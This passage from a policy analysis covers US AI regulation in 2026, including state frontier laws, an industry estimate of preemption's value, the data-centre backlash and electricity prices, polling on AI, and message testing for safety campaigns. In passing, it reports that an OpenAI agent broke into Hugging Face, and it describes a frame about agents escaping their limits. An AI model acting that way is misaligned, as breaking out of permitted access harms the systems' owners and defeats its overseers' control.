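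Small developers are exempt from the main duties of the frontier laws. They object to the many other state laws on AI, with some reason, since 40 states enacted at least one in 2025. But the trade group CCIA took its count of 131 new laws from a list last updated that July, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, so most of the burden it measures came from laws with aims other than AI safety. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law dealt mainly with discrimination, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect, so the projection can't be tested.

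Developers who publish their models' weights have the most to fear from liability for what other people do with modified copies. They often charge nothing for the model, so they can't recover the cost of insurance from its users. SB 1047 never became law, so its actual costs can't be measured.

Investors are divided. After the November elections they sold shares in AI-related companies, partly because they feared pauses in construction, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. But owners of working data centres may benefit from a ban on new ones. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* says they face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

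Cloud firms would have to pay for any required customer checks, and a freeze on data center construction would stop their growth in the United States. Chipmakers can sell to whoever builds elsewhere, so export controls threaten them more directly than a freeze does. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* noted that slower American construction would not necessarily reduce demand for AI computing.

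Workers whose jobs AI could do get almost nothing from a frontier safety law, because a company can comply fully with its safety framework and still sell a product that replaces them. Goldman Sachs expects generative AI to raise American labour productivity by about 15 per cent over a decade, "mainly by automating work tasks". Construction workers, by contrast, stand to gain from AI's growth because it creates work building data centres. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which favours data centres, says they supported 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025, including construction jobs, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*.

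A global catastrophe would also harm countries without frontier developers, but they have no vote in Sacramento or Washington. An American safety law protects them for free, but an American restriction can also cut off their access to AI models, as when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest ones. Some of these countries may gain from opposition to data centres in the United States. The Cato Institute cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a sign that the business could move abroad.

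### Do frontier developers want regulation because it protects them?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Critics often accuse safety advocates of this because some frontier developers support regulation, as Anthropic did with SB 53.

A leading company could gain from rules in several ways. Compliance has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a smaller rival's revenue. If testing, paperwork and an auditor cost $10 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 2 per cent for one that takes in $500 million. A start-up with revenue of $5 million could not pay it. A company that helps to write the rules can also base them on what it already does. And after an accident, it can tell a jury that it followed the law.

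The $500 million revenue threshold greatly weakens the argument about fixed costs, because start-ups are exempt and a company just above the line can afford to comply. But the threshold determines only who must comply. The critics have a better case about the content of the rules, where capture is more likely. Under SB 53 each developer writes its own framework, and under Illinois' SB 315 it chooses its own auditor. A federal law that copied these mild duties and overrode anything stricter would suit the large developers well.

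AI developers seem to accept light rules and resist heavy ones, as most industries do. Their behaviour doesn't fit the idea that they want regulation as a barrier to competitors. If they did, they should have welcomed SB 1047, which was expensive to comply with, yet OpenAI opposed it. Weigel reports that Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, chose as its first target Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act. A developer's endorsement of a bill is therefore little evidence of its motives until someone adds liability or a power to block releases, and the developer has to decide whether to keep supporting it.

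### The $600 billion estimate

Opponents of state regulation argue that it costs everyone by slowing growth. The best-known figure comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which estimates that preemption would be worth $600 billion to the federal budget.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA expects the federal government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. It multiplies a 15 per cent productivity gain for workers who use AI by an assumed 20 per cent rise in adoption from preemption to get a 3 per cent saving.

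The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will make the economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. It assumes that the gain grows to that level from $47 billion in 2026 and that the Treasury collects 17.3 per cent of it. CCIA credits the entire gain to preemption, because its table compares an economy with preemption and the full AI gain to an official baseline without that gain. The calculation therefore assumes that AI will add nothing to American output for ten years if state laws stay in force.

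CCIA says that state laws would "likely slow" adoption "significantly", which is a much weaker claim. If preemption produced half of the tax gain, that part would fall to about $280 billion and the total to about $320 billion. Halving the effect on contracts as well would bring the total to $300 billion. CCIA's calculation for contracts assumes only a 20 per cent rise in adoption. If preemption also produced a fifth of the tax gain, the total would be about $151 billion, with $39 billion from contracts and $112 billion from taxes.

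Six months earlier, the same economist had published a much lower figure in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), which put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The figures differ mainly because the May version held the gain in output at $120 billion every year, while the November version let it grow. Letting it grow is more realistic, and CCIA did choose the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. If AI turns out to be as productive as Goldman Sachs expects, even a small delay would be expensive. But neither version counts the harm that state laws might prevent, and neither has evidence on how much those laws slow adoption, which the estimates depend mainly on.

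### The revolt against data centres

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres use about 4.5 per cent of American electricity and may use between 9.5 and 15 per cent by 2030, as reported in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). Many people blame data centres for rising bills, and the evidence that they raise bills is strongest in the area of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia.

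PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The daily price of a megawatt of capacity jumped from $28.92 for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26 and has since stayed above $300, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Utility Dive reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. Much of that is for data centres that don't exist yet. Forecasts of future data centres accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive.

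Utility Dive (2026) reports that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price from January to July 2026 through these capacity charges. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. Total wholesale costs rose by almost $37 per megawatt-hour in a year, so these charges can account for less than a third of the increase. The monitor's figure excludes any effect that data centres have on energy and transmission prices.

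Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average rise in rates in some counties after a first data centre arrived. But *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026), by EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from utilities, finds that a doubling of data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5 per cent for a given level of demand. To rule out the possibility that data centres simply go where power is cheap, EPRI's researchers used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways to predict where companies would build.

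These results can all be true. A big new customer helps pay for existing wires and plants when a grid has power to spare, but bids up the price for everybody when power is scarce, as it now is in PJM. EPRI studied data centres built from 2015 to 2024, before most of PJM's price increases.

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Trackers include different things, so their counts vary. National Law Review counts 41 measures, of which 40 went against the industry, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's count of 44 approved restrictions. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the result is weaker evidence about the whole country than the headlines suggested. The measures also ranged from permanent bans to extra zoning reviews. The industry's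 only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

Wilson would have expected close fights with mixed results, since both sides had a lot at stake. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Even if that ratio is exaggerated, the companies and their allies lost despite having far more money.

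Olson's theory helps to explain why the money didn't decide the outcome. People who live beside a proposed site are also a small group with much at stake, and they already know one another. Organising also took little effort. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that nine Ohio communities used text modelled on a proposal by Conserve Ohio, a statewide group. None of them had to draft a law from scratch. Household bills then gave people who lived farther away a reason to vote with those near the site. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes affordability as the concern that tied the campaigns together.

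How officials acted also mattered. Piqua's commissioners had approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta in an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings. Voters there banned any data centre above 25 megawatts and removed three commissioners, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill to stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. According to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), that law would have to include federal review of AI products before release, protection against job losses and higher bills, a right for communities to refuse data centres, and a share of AI companies' wealth for the public. After the election Sanders called for an immediate national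 moratorium, and on 17 November a group of leading and incoming House Democrats did the same, according to News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

Some Democrats object to a moratorium. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First", and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called it "idiocy". Free-market critics add that a national ban would take away the local choice that Ohio's voters had just exercised, because a town that wants a data centre could not have one. Loudoun County in Virginia, for example, has used tax revenue from data centres to cut residents' car tax.

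### Would fewer data centres mean less catastrophic risk?

Local limits probably make very little difference to catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts are due to come online by 2027. The delayed developments equal about 6 per cent of that capacity. If computing capacity doubled every year, losing 6 per cent would set the industry back by roughly a month.

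Opposition may delay more projects than this count implies, because protests and lawsuits can stop a project without a ban. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). But a company can take a blocked project to another town, and most of the projects already under way in Ohio look likely to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic are also seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware, some of which would fit under the common 25-megawatt cap.

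The measures are also poorly targeted at the danger. Most data centre work is ordinary cloud computing, as WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) notes, although AI drives most new construction. Capping a building's power use does not affect whether the company tests its models or contains its agents. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face from computers that already existed.

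A national moratorium could do more because it would slow the growth of computing in the country that leads the field, which might give researchers and regulators time to catch up. But companies might build abroad, where American regulators have less power over them, and China might narrow the gap. The more promising feature of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is its bargain. The industry wants to build, and Congress would let it in exchange for review before release. If Congress dropped that condition and kept only the ones about utility bills and noise, households might be better off, but the catastrophic risk would be about the same.

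### Giving the public a share

People benefit when the chance of catastrophe falls, but they cannot see it fall, so some proposals would give them something they can notice, such as money.

CCIA, which supports preemption, suggests that its $600 billion could pay for a single "AI dividend check" of $2,500 for every adult citizen. With only half of the tax gain, the check would be about $1,300. Alaska has paid residents a yearly share of its oil fund since 1982, which shows that a permanent dividend is possible, though the governor cut the payment by about half in 2016 when the budget was short. Reason objects that a mandate to share AI wealth is unnecessary, because customers already get a service worth more than its price and anyone with a retirement account probably owns shares in the large AI companies. That is partly right, but the richest tenth of American households own most of the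 stock.

Safety advocates have their own reason to be careful with dividends. People who receive a yearly cheque from AI profits will want those profits to grow, and a regulator who stops a dangerous release would cut their income.

The same conflict is sharper when the government owns shares. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the Cato Institute notes calls in the summer of 2026 for public investment in leading AI companies. If profits were enormous, the public would gain automatically, without Congress having to guess the right tax rate in advance. But the government would then be regulating a company in which it had invested, and it might favour that company over rivals. An independent fund with non-voting shares would reduce the problem, although the Treasury would still lose money whenever a regulator halted a product.

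Workers might prefer a wage guarantee. A federal programme for people who lost jobs to imports once paid older workers half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Such a scheme would be harder to run for AI, because someone would have to decide whether AI caused a particular dismissal, and a graduate whom nobody hires has no old wage to insure. Retraining is difficult for a different reason: nobody knows which occupations will be safe in five years. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill goes further by requiring Congress to prevent displacement altogether. Taken literally, that would rule out much of the productivity gain, if Goldman Sachs is right about where the gain comes from.

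Payments to the places that host data centres are easier to arrange, but they don't always work. In Urbana, Ohio, the developer Thor Equities offered $50 million to settle a lawsuit and build its project. That is about $4,500 for each of the city's 11,000 or so residents, but voters still banned any data centre above 7.5 megawatts. A lack of trust may be part of the problem. After the election, an industry group published a voluntary "Good Actor Pledge" for its members to pay for their own power and invest in local communities. The Ohio village of Perry chose a firmer approach, with an ordinance that makes developers financially responsible for the jobs and tax revenue they promise.

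Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, has proposed a change that would reach many more people. Technology companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from higher bills, but Bowring told Utility Dive that they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then stop paying for data centres that may never be built. The companies would pay more but get a reliable supply, and households would see the difference in their bills without waiting for AI profits.

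## Reading public opinion without being misled

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. This figure measures support, or which side people take, so it doesn't back up a campaigner's claim that the public demands regulation. In the exit polls of November 2026, no measurable share of voters named AI as their top issue. That question was meant to measure salience, or how much an issue matters to voters, but it could not have registered AI, so the result doesn't back up a lobbyist's claim that voters don't care.

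### Three kinds of question

Safety advocates can most easily get a favourable poll result by asking people whether they agree with having rules. In the same Gallup survey, 97 per cent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and some people agree with almost any reasonable statement a pollster puts to them. A result like this shows that few members of the public oppose a rule, but not whether anyone would notice if the legislature dropped it.

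Gallup's 80 per cent comes from a harder question. People had to choose between keeping the rules even if that slowed development and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules, and only 9 per cent chose speed. This is better evidence of support, because people chose the rules after hearing about a drawback. The drawback was vague, though, and Gallup didn't ask anyone to give up a job, a tax cut or a lead over China. Gallup also put safety and data security into one option, so someone who worries only about leaked medical records gave the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

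In September 2026, 55 per cent of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI would be a good thing. That is 25 points below Gallup's earlier figure, even though the Hugging Face breach happened between the two polls. The polls offered different response options, so the gap isn't a precise measure, but people seem more willing to accept slower development for the sake of safety than to want it as a goal in itself.

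Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem or to rank several. The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI risk, ran such a poll in June 2025 in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The paper also examines online searches, which show what people think about when no pollster is prompting them. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and summits, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

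These answers are consistent with each other. The same person may want AI companies to follow rules, accept slower progress to get them, and still vote based on grocery prices.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | A little over 3,000 US adults | Should AI safety and security be subject to rules? | 97% yes |
| Gallup, same survey | The same people | Keep the rules and go slower, or go faster with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
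| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Seismic, June 2025 | About 2,000 people in each of five countries | How important is AI beside other problems? | Below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment |

### What the exit polls measured

Two figures from NBC's exit poll made AI look like a major election issue. Two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit (2026). *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 56 per cent said data centres were either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23 per cent) or a "major" factor in it (33 per cent).

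Other networks published similar results, but these don't count as independent confirmation, because networks that report the same number are usually reporting the same interviews. The research company SSRS interviews voters for a consortium of news organisations, and Correio Braziliense's *Economia e democracia foram os temas mais importantes para americanos nas eleições* (2026) put the number of respondents at more than 79,000. SSRS (2025) listed NBC, CNN, CBS, ABC, Fox and the Associated Press as users of its poll the year before.

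Voters in the poll also picked their most important issue from a list. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's results as 39 per cent for the economy, 32 for democracy, 14 for immigration, 8 for health care, 4 for foreign policy and 3 for crime. These add up to 100, so AI was almost certainly not on the list, and the results can't show how many voters would have chosen it.

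The question about crucial and major factors has the opposite defect. Voters could apply those labels to as many issues as they liked, so someone who had hardly thought about data centres could call them a major factor once the pollster brought them up. Prompting almost certainly raised the 56 per cent. Voters applied the label freely to other issues too. About nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that more than half called corruption "crucial", over twice the share for data centres.

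Still, prompting can't explain the whole result. If voters had said yes to everything, data centres would have scored about as high as corruption, but 44 per cent did not call them even a major factor. The 23 per cent share for "crucial" is probably a better guide to salience than the 56 per cent, although those voters were prompted too. SSRS could measure the prompt's effect by asking a random half of its sample what decided their vote before mentioning any issue.

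Many voters who call limiting data centres important put other issues first when they vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the last days of the campaign, reported in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 42 per cent of registered voters said limiting data centres was very important or the most important issue, slightly more than the 38 per cent who said so about keeping transgender girls out of women's sports. But when voters named the top issue for their own vote, 48 per cent chose the cost of living, 26 per cent democratic norms and 13 per cent immigration, which leaves at most 13 per cent for AI and every other subject combined. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found the same pattern, with voters strongly opposing data centres but ranking them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to the Free Press Journal.

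These voters also may not have been thinking about AI. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the exit-poll item as "data centers", the Free Press Journal as "AI and data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) as "AI data centers". Someone angry about a noisy data center would say yes to all three wordings, while a voter afraid of rogue AI agents might say yes only to the second.

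Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI. But in an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, only 13 per cent of respondents gave distrust of AI or its industry as their reason for opposing data centres. More mentioned the environment (28 per cent) or their quality of life (15 per cent), and 10 per cent mentioned utility bills, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good are also the ones who oppose data centres nearby, which supports Steinhauser's view, but water and noise come to mind first. An advocate who cites the 56 per cent as a mandate for testing frontier models is claiming the support of voters who may never have heard of such tests.

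### How a majority of 80 per cent loses

Imagine 1,000 voters, of whom 800 favour an AI safety rule and 200 oppose it. Candidate A supports the rule and candidate B opposes it. If nobody cared about the rule, the candidates would tie at 500 votes each.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of the rule's supporters, or 16 people, vote on it alone, while 15 per cent of its opponents, or 30 people, do the same. The other 954 voters still split evenly. A gets 477 + 16 = 493 votes and B gets 477 + 30 = 507, so B wins despite holding a position that four in five voters reject.

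More generally, let *p* be the share of voters who favour the rule, *s* the share of those supporters who vote on it alone, and *o* the share of opponents who do. If other voters split evenly, the majority position loses votes whenever

(1 − *p*) × *o* > *p* × *s*.

With 80 per cent support, this happens when opponents are more than four times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue alone.

Candidate A's allies could persuade 100 of the 200 opponents, which would raise support to 90 per cent. If the proportions of single-issue voters stayed the same, A would then have 18 of them and B would have 15. Alternatively, without changing anyone's opinion of the rule, the allies could get 16 more existing supporters to base their vote on it. A would then win by 32 single-issue voters to 30. When support is already at 80 per cent, a campaign should probably focus on getting supporters to vote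 on the issue rather than on raising support further.

The example makes the minority look stronger than it often is. A swing of this size moves the result by 1.4 percentage points, so it matters only in a close race. The effect also depends on how single-issue voters would have voted otherwise. If all 30 opponents already belonged to B's party, they would have been among B's original 500 votes, and A would lose no votes from them. If the 16 supporters had started out evenly divided, A would then win by 508 to 492.

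Polls have not found a large group of Americans who would vote against a candidate for supporting AI safety rules, and such a group would be hard to find when only 9 per cent chose speed in Gallup's survey. Companies and investors have few votes, but they can pay for advertising that changes how other people vote. On data centres, the most committed voters have mostly favoured restriction, which helps explain why local majorities got what they wanted.

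### Has the public become more afraid or less?

Safety advocates also quote conflicting figures on public concern about losing control of AI. One claim is that Seismic's five-country survey showed this concern falling from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach, who works at Seismic, and his colleagues describe it as steady at around 60 per cent, and cite the same survey as one of their sources.

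Seismic surveyed people only in June 2025, so it could not have measured a two-year fall unless it asked them to recall their earlier views. The 67 per cent therefore probably comes from an older poll. The "around 60 per cent" is a rounded summary of various polls. Neither claim comes with the question people answered, so the figures can't be compared. For example, if 36 per cent of people were very concerned and another 24 per cent somewhat concerned, one writer could report 36 per cent and another 60 per cent from the same answers. A writer who compared that 36 per cent with an older poll's total for both answers could wrongly conclude that concern had fallen sharply.

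So there is no good evidence that concern fell sharply, and only a little that it held steady. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite some polls in which concern about AI's harms declined. They also report that most people consider a catastrophe unlikely. Concern can still be widespread, because people can worry about a house fire without expecting one, but a poll about likelihood will make the public look much calmer than a poll about worry.

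A reliable trend requires the same pollster to repeat the same question. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in June 2025. In the 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, only 10 per cent were more excited. Concern rose around the time ChatGPT appeared and then levelled off. Pew's question doesn't mention loss of control, so the answers don't show how worried people are about that in particular, but they give no sign that the public was becoming more relaxed about AI.

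Differences in wording matter less when opinion moves a long way. In September 2025 a Heatmap poll found the public evenly split on data centres, with 44 per cent in favour, according to Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). At most 56 per cent could have been opposed. Gallup found about 70 per cent opposed to a data centre in their area in May 2026, and the NBC exit poll found 76 per cent in November, so some of the increase must be real.

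### Party, sex and income

General concern about AI is not partisan so far. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, though Republicans had been more worried in earlier years. In Gallup's survey, large majorities of both parties preferred safety rules to faster AI development, with a larger majority among Democrats. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covers a September 2026 AP-NORC poll that found Americans had become more worried about AI's effect on the environment.

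The parties differ more when a question involves the government. In 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Some of that gap probably reflects Trump being president, and it could reverse under a Democrat.

Data centres are the issue most likely to open a partisan divide. In the August 2026 survey that Talking Points Memo covers, 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed having one in their community. If about 300 of the 1,000 respondents were Republicans, the margin of error on their figure is roughly 6 points, so that survey alone can't establish that a majority of Republicans were opposed. The much larger exit poll did find a majority, according to CBS News.

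CBS News also reports that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. This is weaker evidence of polarisation than it sounds, because opponents made up about three-quarters of the electorate, and a group that large will usually lean the same way as the country. The August survey provides a better test, since opponents were more likely to favour Democratic candidates even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic differences. But a single survey can't show whether data centres pushed people toward the Democrats or people who already leaned that way picked up their opposition from Democratic candidates.

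Politicians have so far given voters mixed signals. Trump defended data centres and said people who wanted to live in "squalor" should do without them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but announced a halt to new permits once the backlash grew. The issue can stay bipartisan as long as Republican officials keep following their voters, as Abbott did. If those voters adopt Trump's position instead, the Republican figure should fall well below 50 per cent when pollsters repeat the question, while the Democratic figure holds. That divide would also reduce the advocates' leverage, because voters who already belong to one party, like candidate B's 30 opponents, can't threaten to leave the other.

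Sex and income may divide people more than party does. Only 31 per cent of respondents in Seismic's survey were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were substantially more worried than men and better-off people, who were more optimistic. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that poorer people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. They note that wealthier people also trust institutions more, which fits this explanation, but wealthier people might instead be more optimistic because they have safer jobs or get more use out of the tools.

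The income gap may also cause a survey of all adults to overstate how worried the electorate is about AI, because poorer Americans vote less often. Officials can underestimate that worry, because the donors and executives they meet are mostly well off and likely to be more hopeful about AI than voters are.

### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 50 per cent of people in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share of any country. The median was 34 per cent, and in South Korea it was only 16 per cent. Advocates who assume that people everywhere share American fears will overestimate the demand for strict rules, especially in parts of Asia. They can't use Seismic's survey to correct this mistake, because all five countries it covered are in Europe or North America.

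However, people can want regulation without being especially frightened. In the United Kingdom, 89 per cent want an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and only 15 per cent think there is enough regulation now. 84 per cent worry that the government puts the technology industry ahead of public safety. But these questions again measure support, and Britons in Seismic's survey, like the Americans, considered other problems more pressing than AI.

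Pew also asked whom people trust to regulate AI. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Foreigners therefore trust the two countries with the leading developers less than they trust the EU to write the rules.

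## Choosing and testing a message

Most people already support rules for AI, but few base their vote on the issue, so safety advocates need a message that gets supporters to act. Political messages are usually short stories in which a villain harms a victim and a remedy would put things right. The choice of villain determines which laws look like a remedy.

### The stories on offer

Safety advocates and their allies use the first seven frames below. Their opponents use the last three.

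| Frame | Villain | Victim | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Companies racing to build superintelligence | Everyone | Stop building it |
| Loss of control | Agents that escape their limits, and careless developers | Anyone whose systems the agents enter | Testing, containment, a way to shut models down |
| Jobs | Employers who replace staff with AI | Workers and new graduates | Job protection, wage support |
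| Children | Companies that offer harmful chatbots to minors | Children and their parents | Age limits, liability |
| Corporate power | Billionaire owners | Citizens who have no say | Antitrust law, taxes, public control |
| "Pro-human" | Anyone who treats people as replaceable | Human work, friendship and judgement | Keep people in charge of decisions |
| National security | Terrorists and hostile states | The nation | Government testing, secure laboratories, export controls |
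| Race with China | China, and officials who slow American firms | American power and prosperity | Build faster |
| "Patchwork" | State legislatures with conflicting rules | Start-ups and their customers | One light federal standard |
| "Doomer" | Activists who spread panic | People who would miss out on cures and growth | Ignore the activists |

Warnings about extinction and loss of control describe the same danger at different stages, but they call for different laws. If any superintelligent AI would kill everyone, audits look far too weak and only a ban makes sense. Better containment may be enough if the problem is agents escaping from badly built test environments.

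The corporate-power story is the most flexible, because almost any complaint about AI fits it. But Congress could address concerns about corporate power by breaking up the largest developer, which might leave three smaller companies training equally dangerous models. A "pro-human" message can appeal to both a union member and a churchgoer, but almost everyone is pro-human, so a legislator can't tell from the phrase how to vote.

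Advocates can cite China to argue for export controls and for protecting laboratories from theft by spies, but lobbyists also cite it to argue against any delay. An advocate who emphasizes the Chinese threat therefore also helps the lobbyists.

The word "patchwork" makes fifty state legislatures sound like a mess that Congress should clean up. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put the idea into the name of a bill that promises to end "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism*. Unlike the other frames, "doomer" targets the speaker rather than a policy, giving the audience a reason to dismiss the speaker before hearing the argument.

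### The Seismic test

The Seismic Foundation tested several of the advocates' themes against one another on 20 and 21 October 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues used 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They recruited 1,063 Americans through online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

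Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the one that made them most want to act and the one that made them least want to, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

Respondents were shown messages 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 times, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. If people had chosen at random, they would have picked each message as best about 885 times and as worst about as often. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its worst picks from its best picks and divide by the number of showings. For example, a message with 1,200 best picks and 600 worst picks would score (1,200 − 600) / 3,540, or about 0.17.

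Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last.

Messages about jobs did best, but campaigners have two reasons to prefer messages about children. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw politics as the solution, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores of any theme, so a campaign that chooses this theme is less likely to pick a weak message.

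Preferences also varied by audience. People over 65 responded most strongly to the jobs and children themes, while those aged 25 to 34 preferred the inequality theme. Even people without children ranked the children theme second. Weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. In the paper's results section, existential risk was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although it is described in the abstract as performing worst "across all demographics".

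These scores only rank the messages against each other. Every question produced one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores across all 18 messages must add up to zero. The same ranking could appear whether every message would move people to act or none would. The test also had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show whether a campaign's jobs message would produce even one extra call to Congress. It didn't measure action either, but asked people to guess what would persuade them, which they may not be good at.

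Each message was shown thousands of times, so the random error in each score is small. The theme averages are less reliable because each rested on only three messages, and one bad message could pull the average down. This happened to mental health, where a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" scored very badly. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero. Existential risk might also have scored better with different wording.

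Seismic also campaigns on AI, and its June survey had already led it to favour jobs and relationships as themes. There is no sign that it rigged the test, and it took care to match the messages' length. But people who think extinction is a bad theme are unlikely to write the best possible messages about it. A fairer test would have each theme's supporters write the messages for it.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction do badly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. Their results cast some doubt on the first, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind but scored better than messages about existential risk.

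### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics concerned with present harms fear that the extinction frame is so effective that it draws attention away from those harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the distraction argument needs two causal claims: that talk of existential risk causes something, such as hype and investment in AI, and that this then draws attention away from present harms. The first claim is doubtful because ChatGPT's release may have caused both the investment and the talk.

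Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives distract individual readers. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, and published their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

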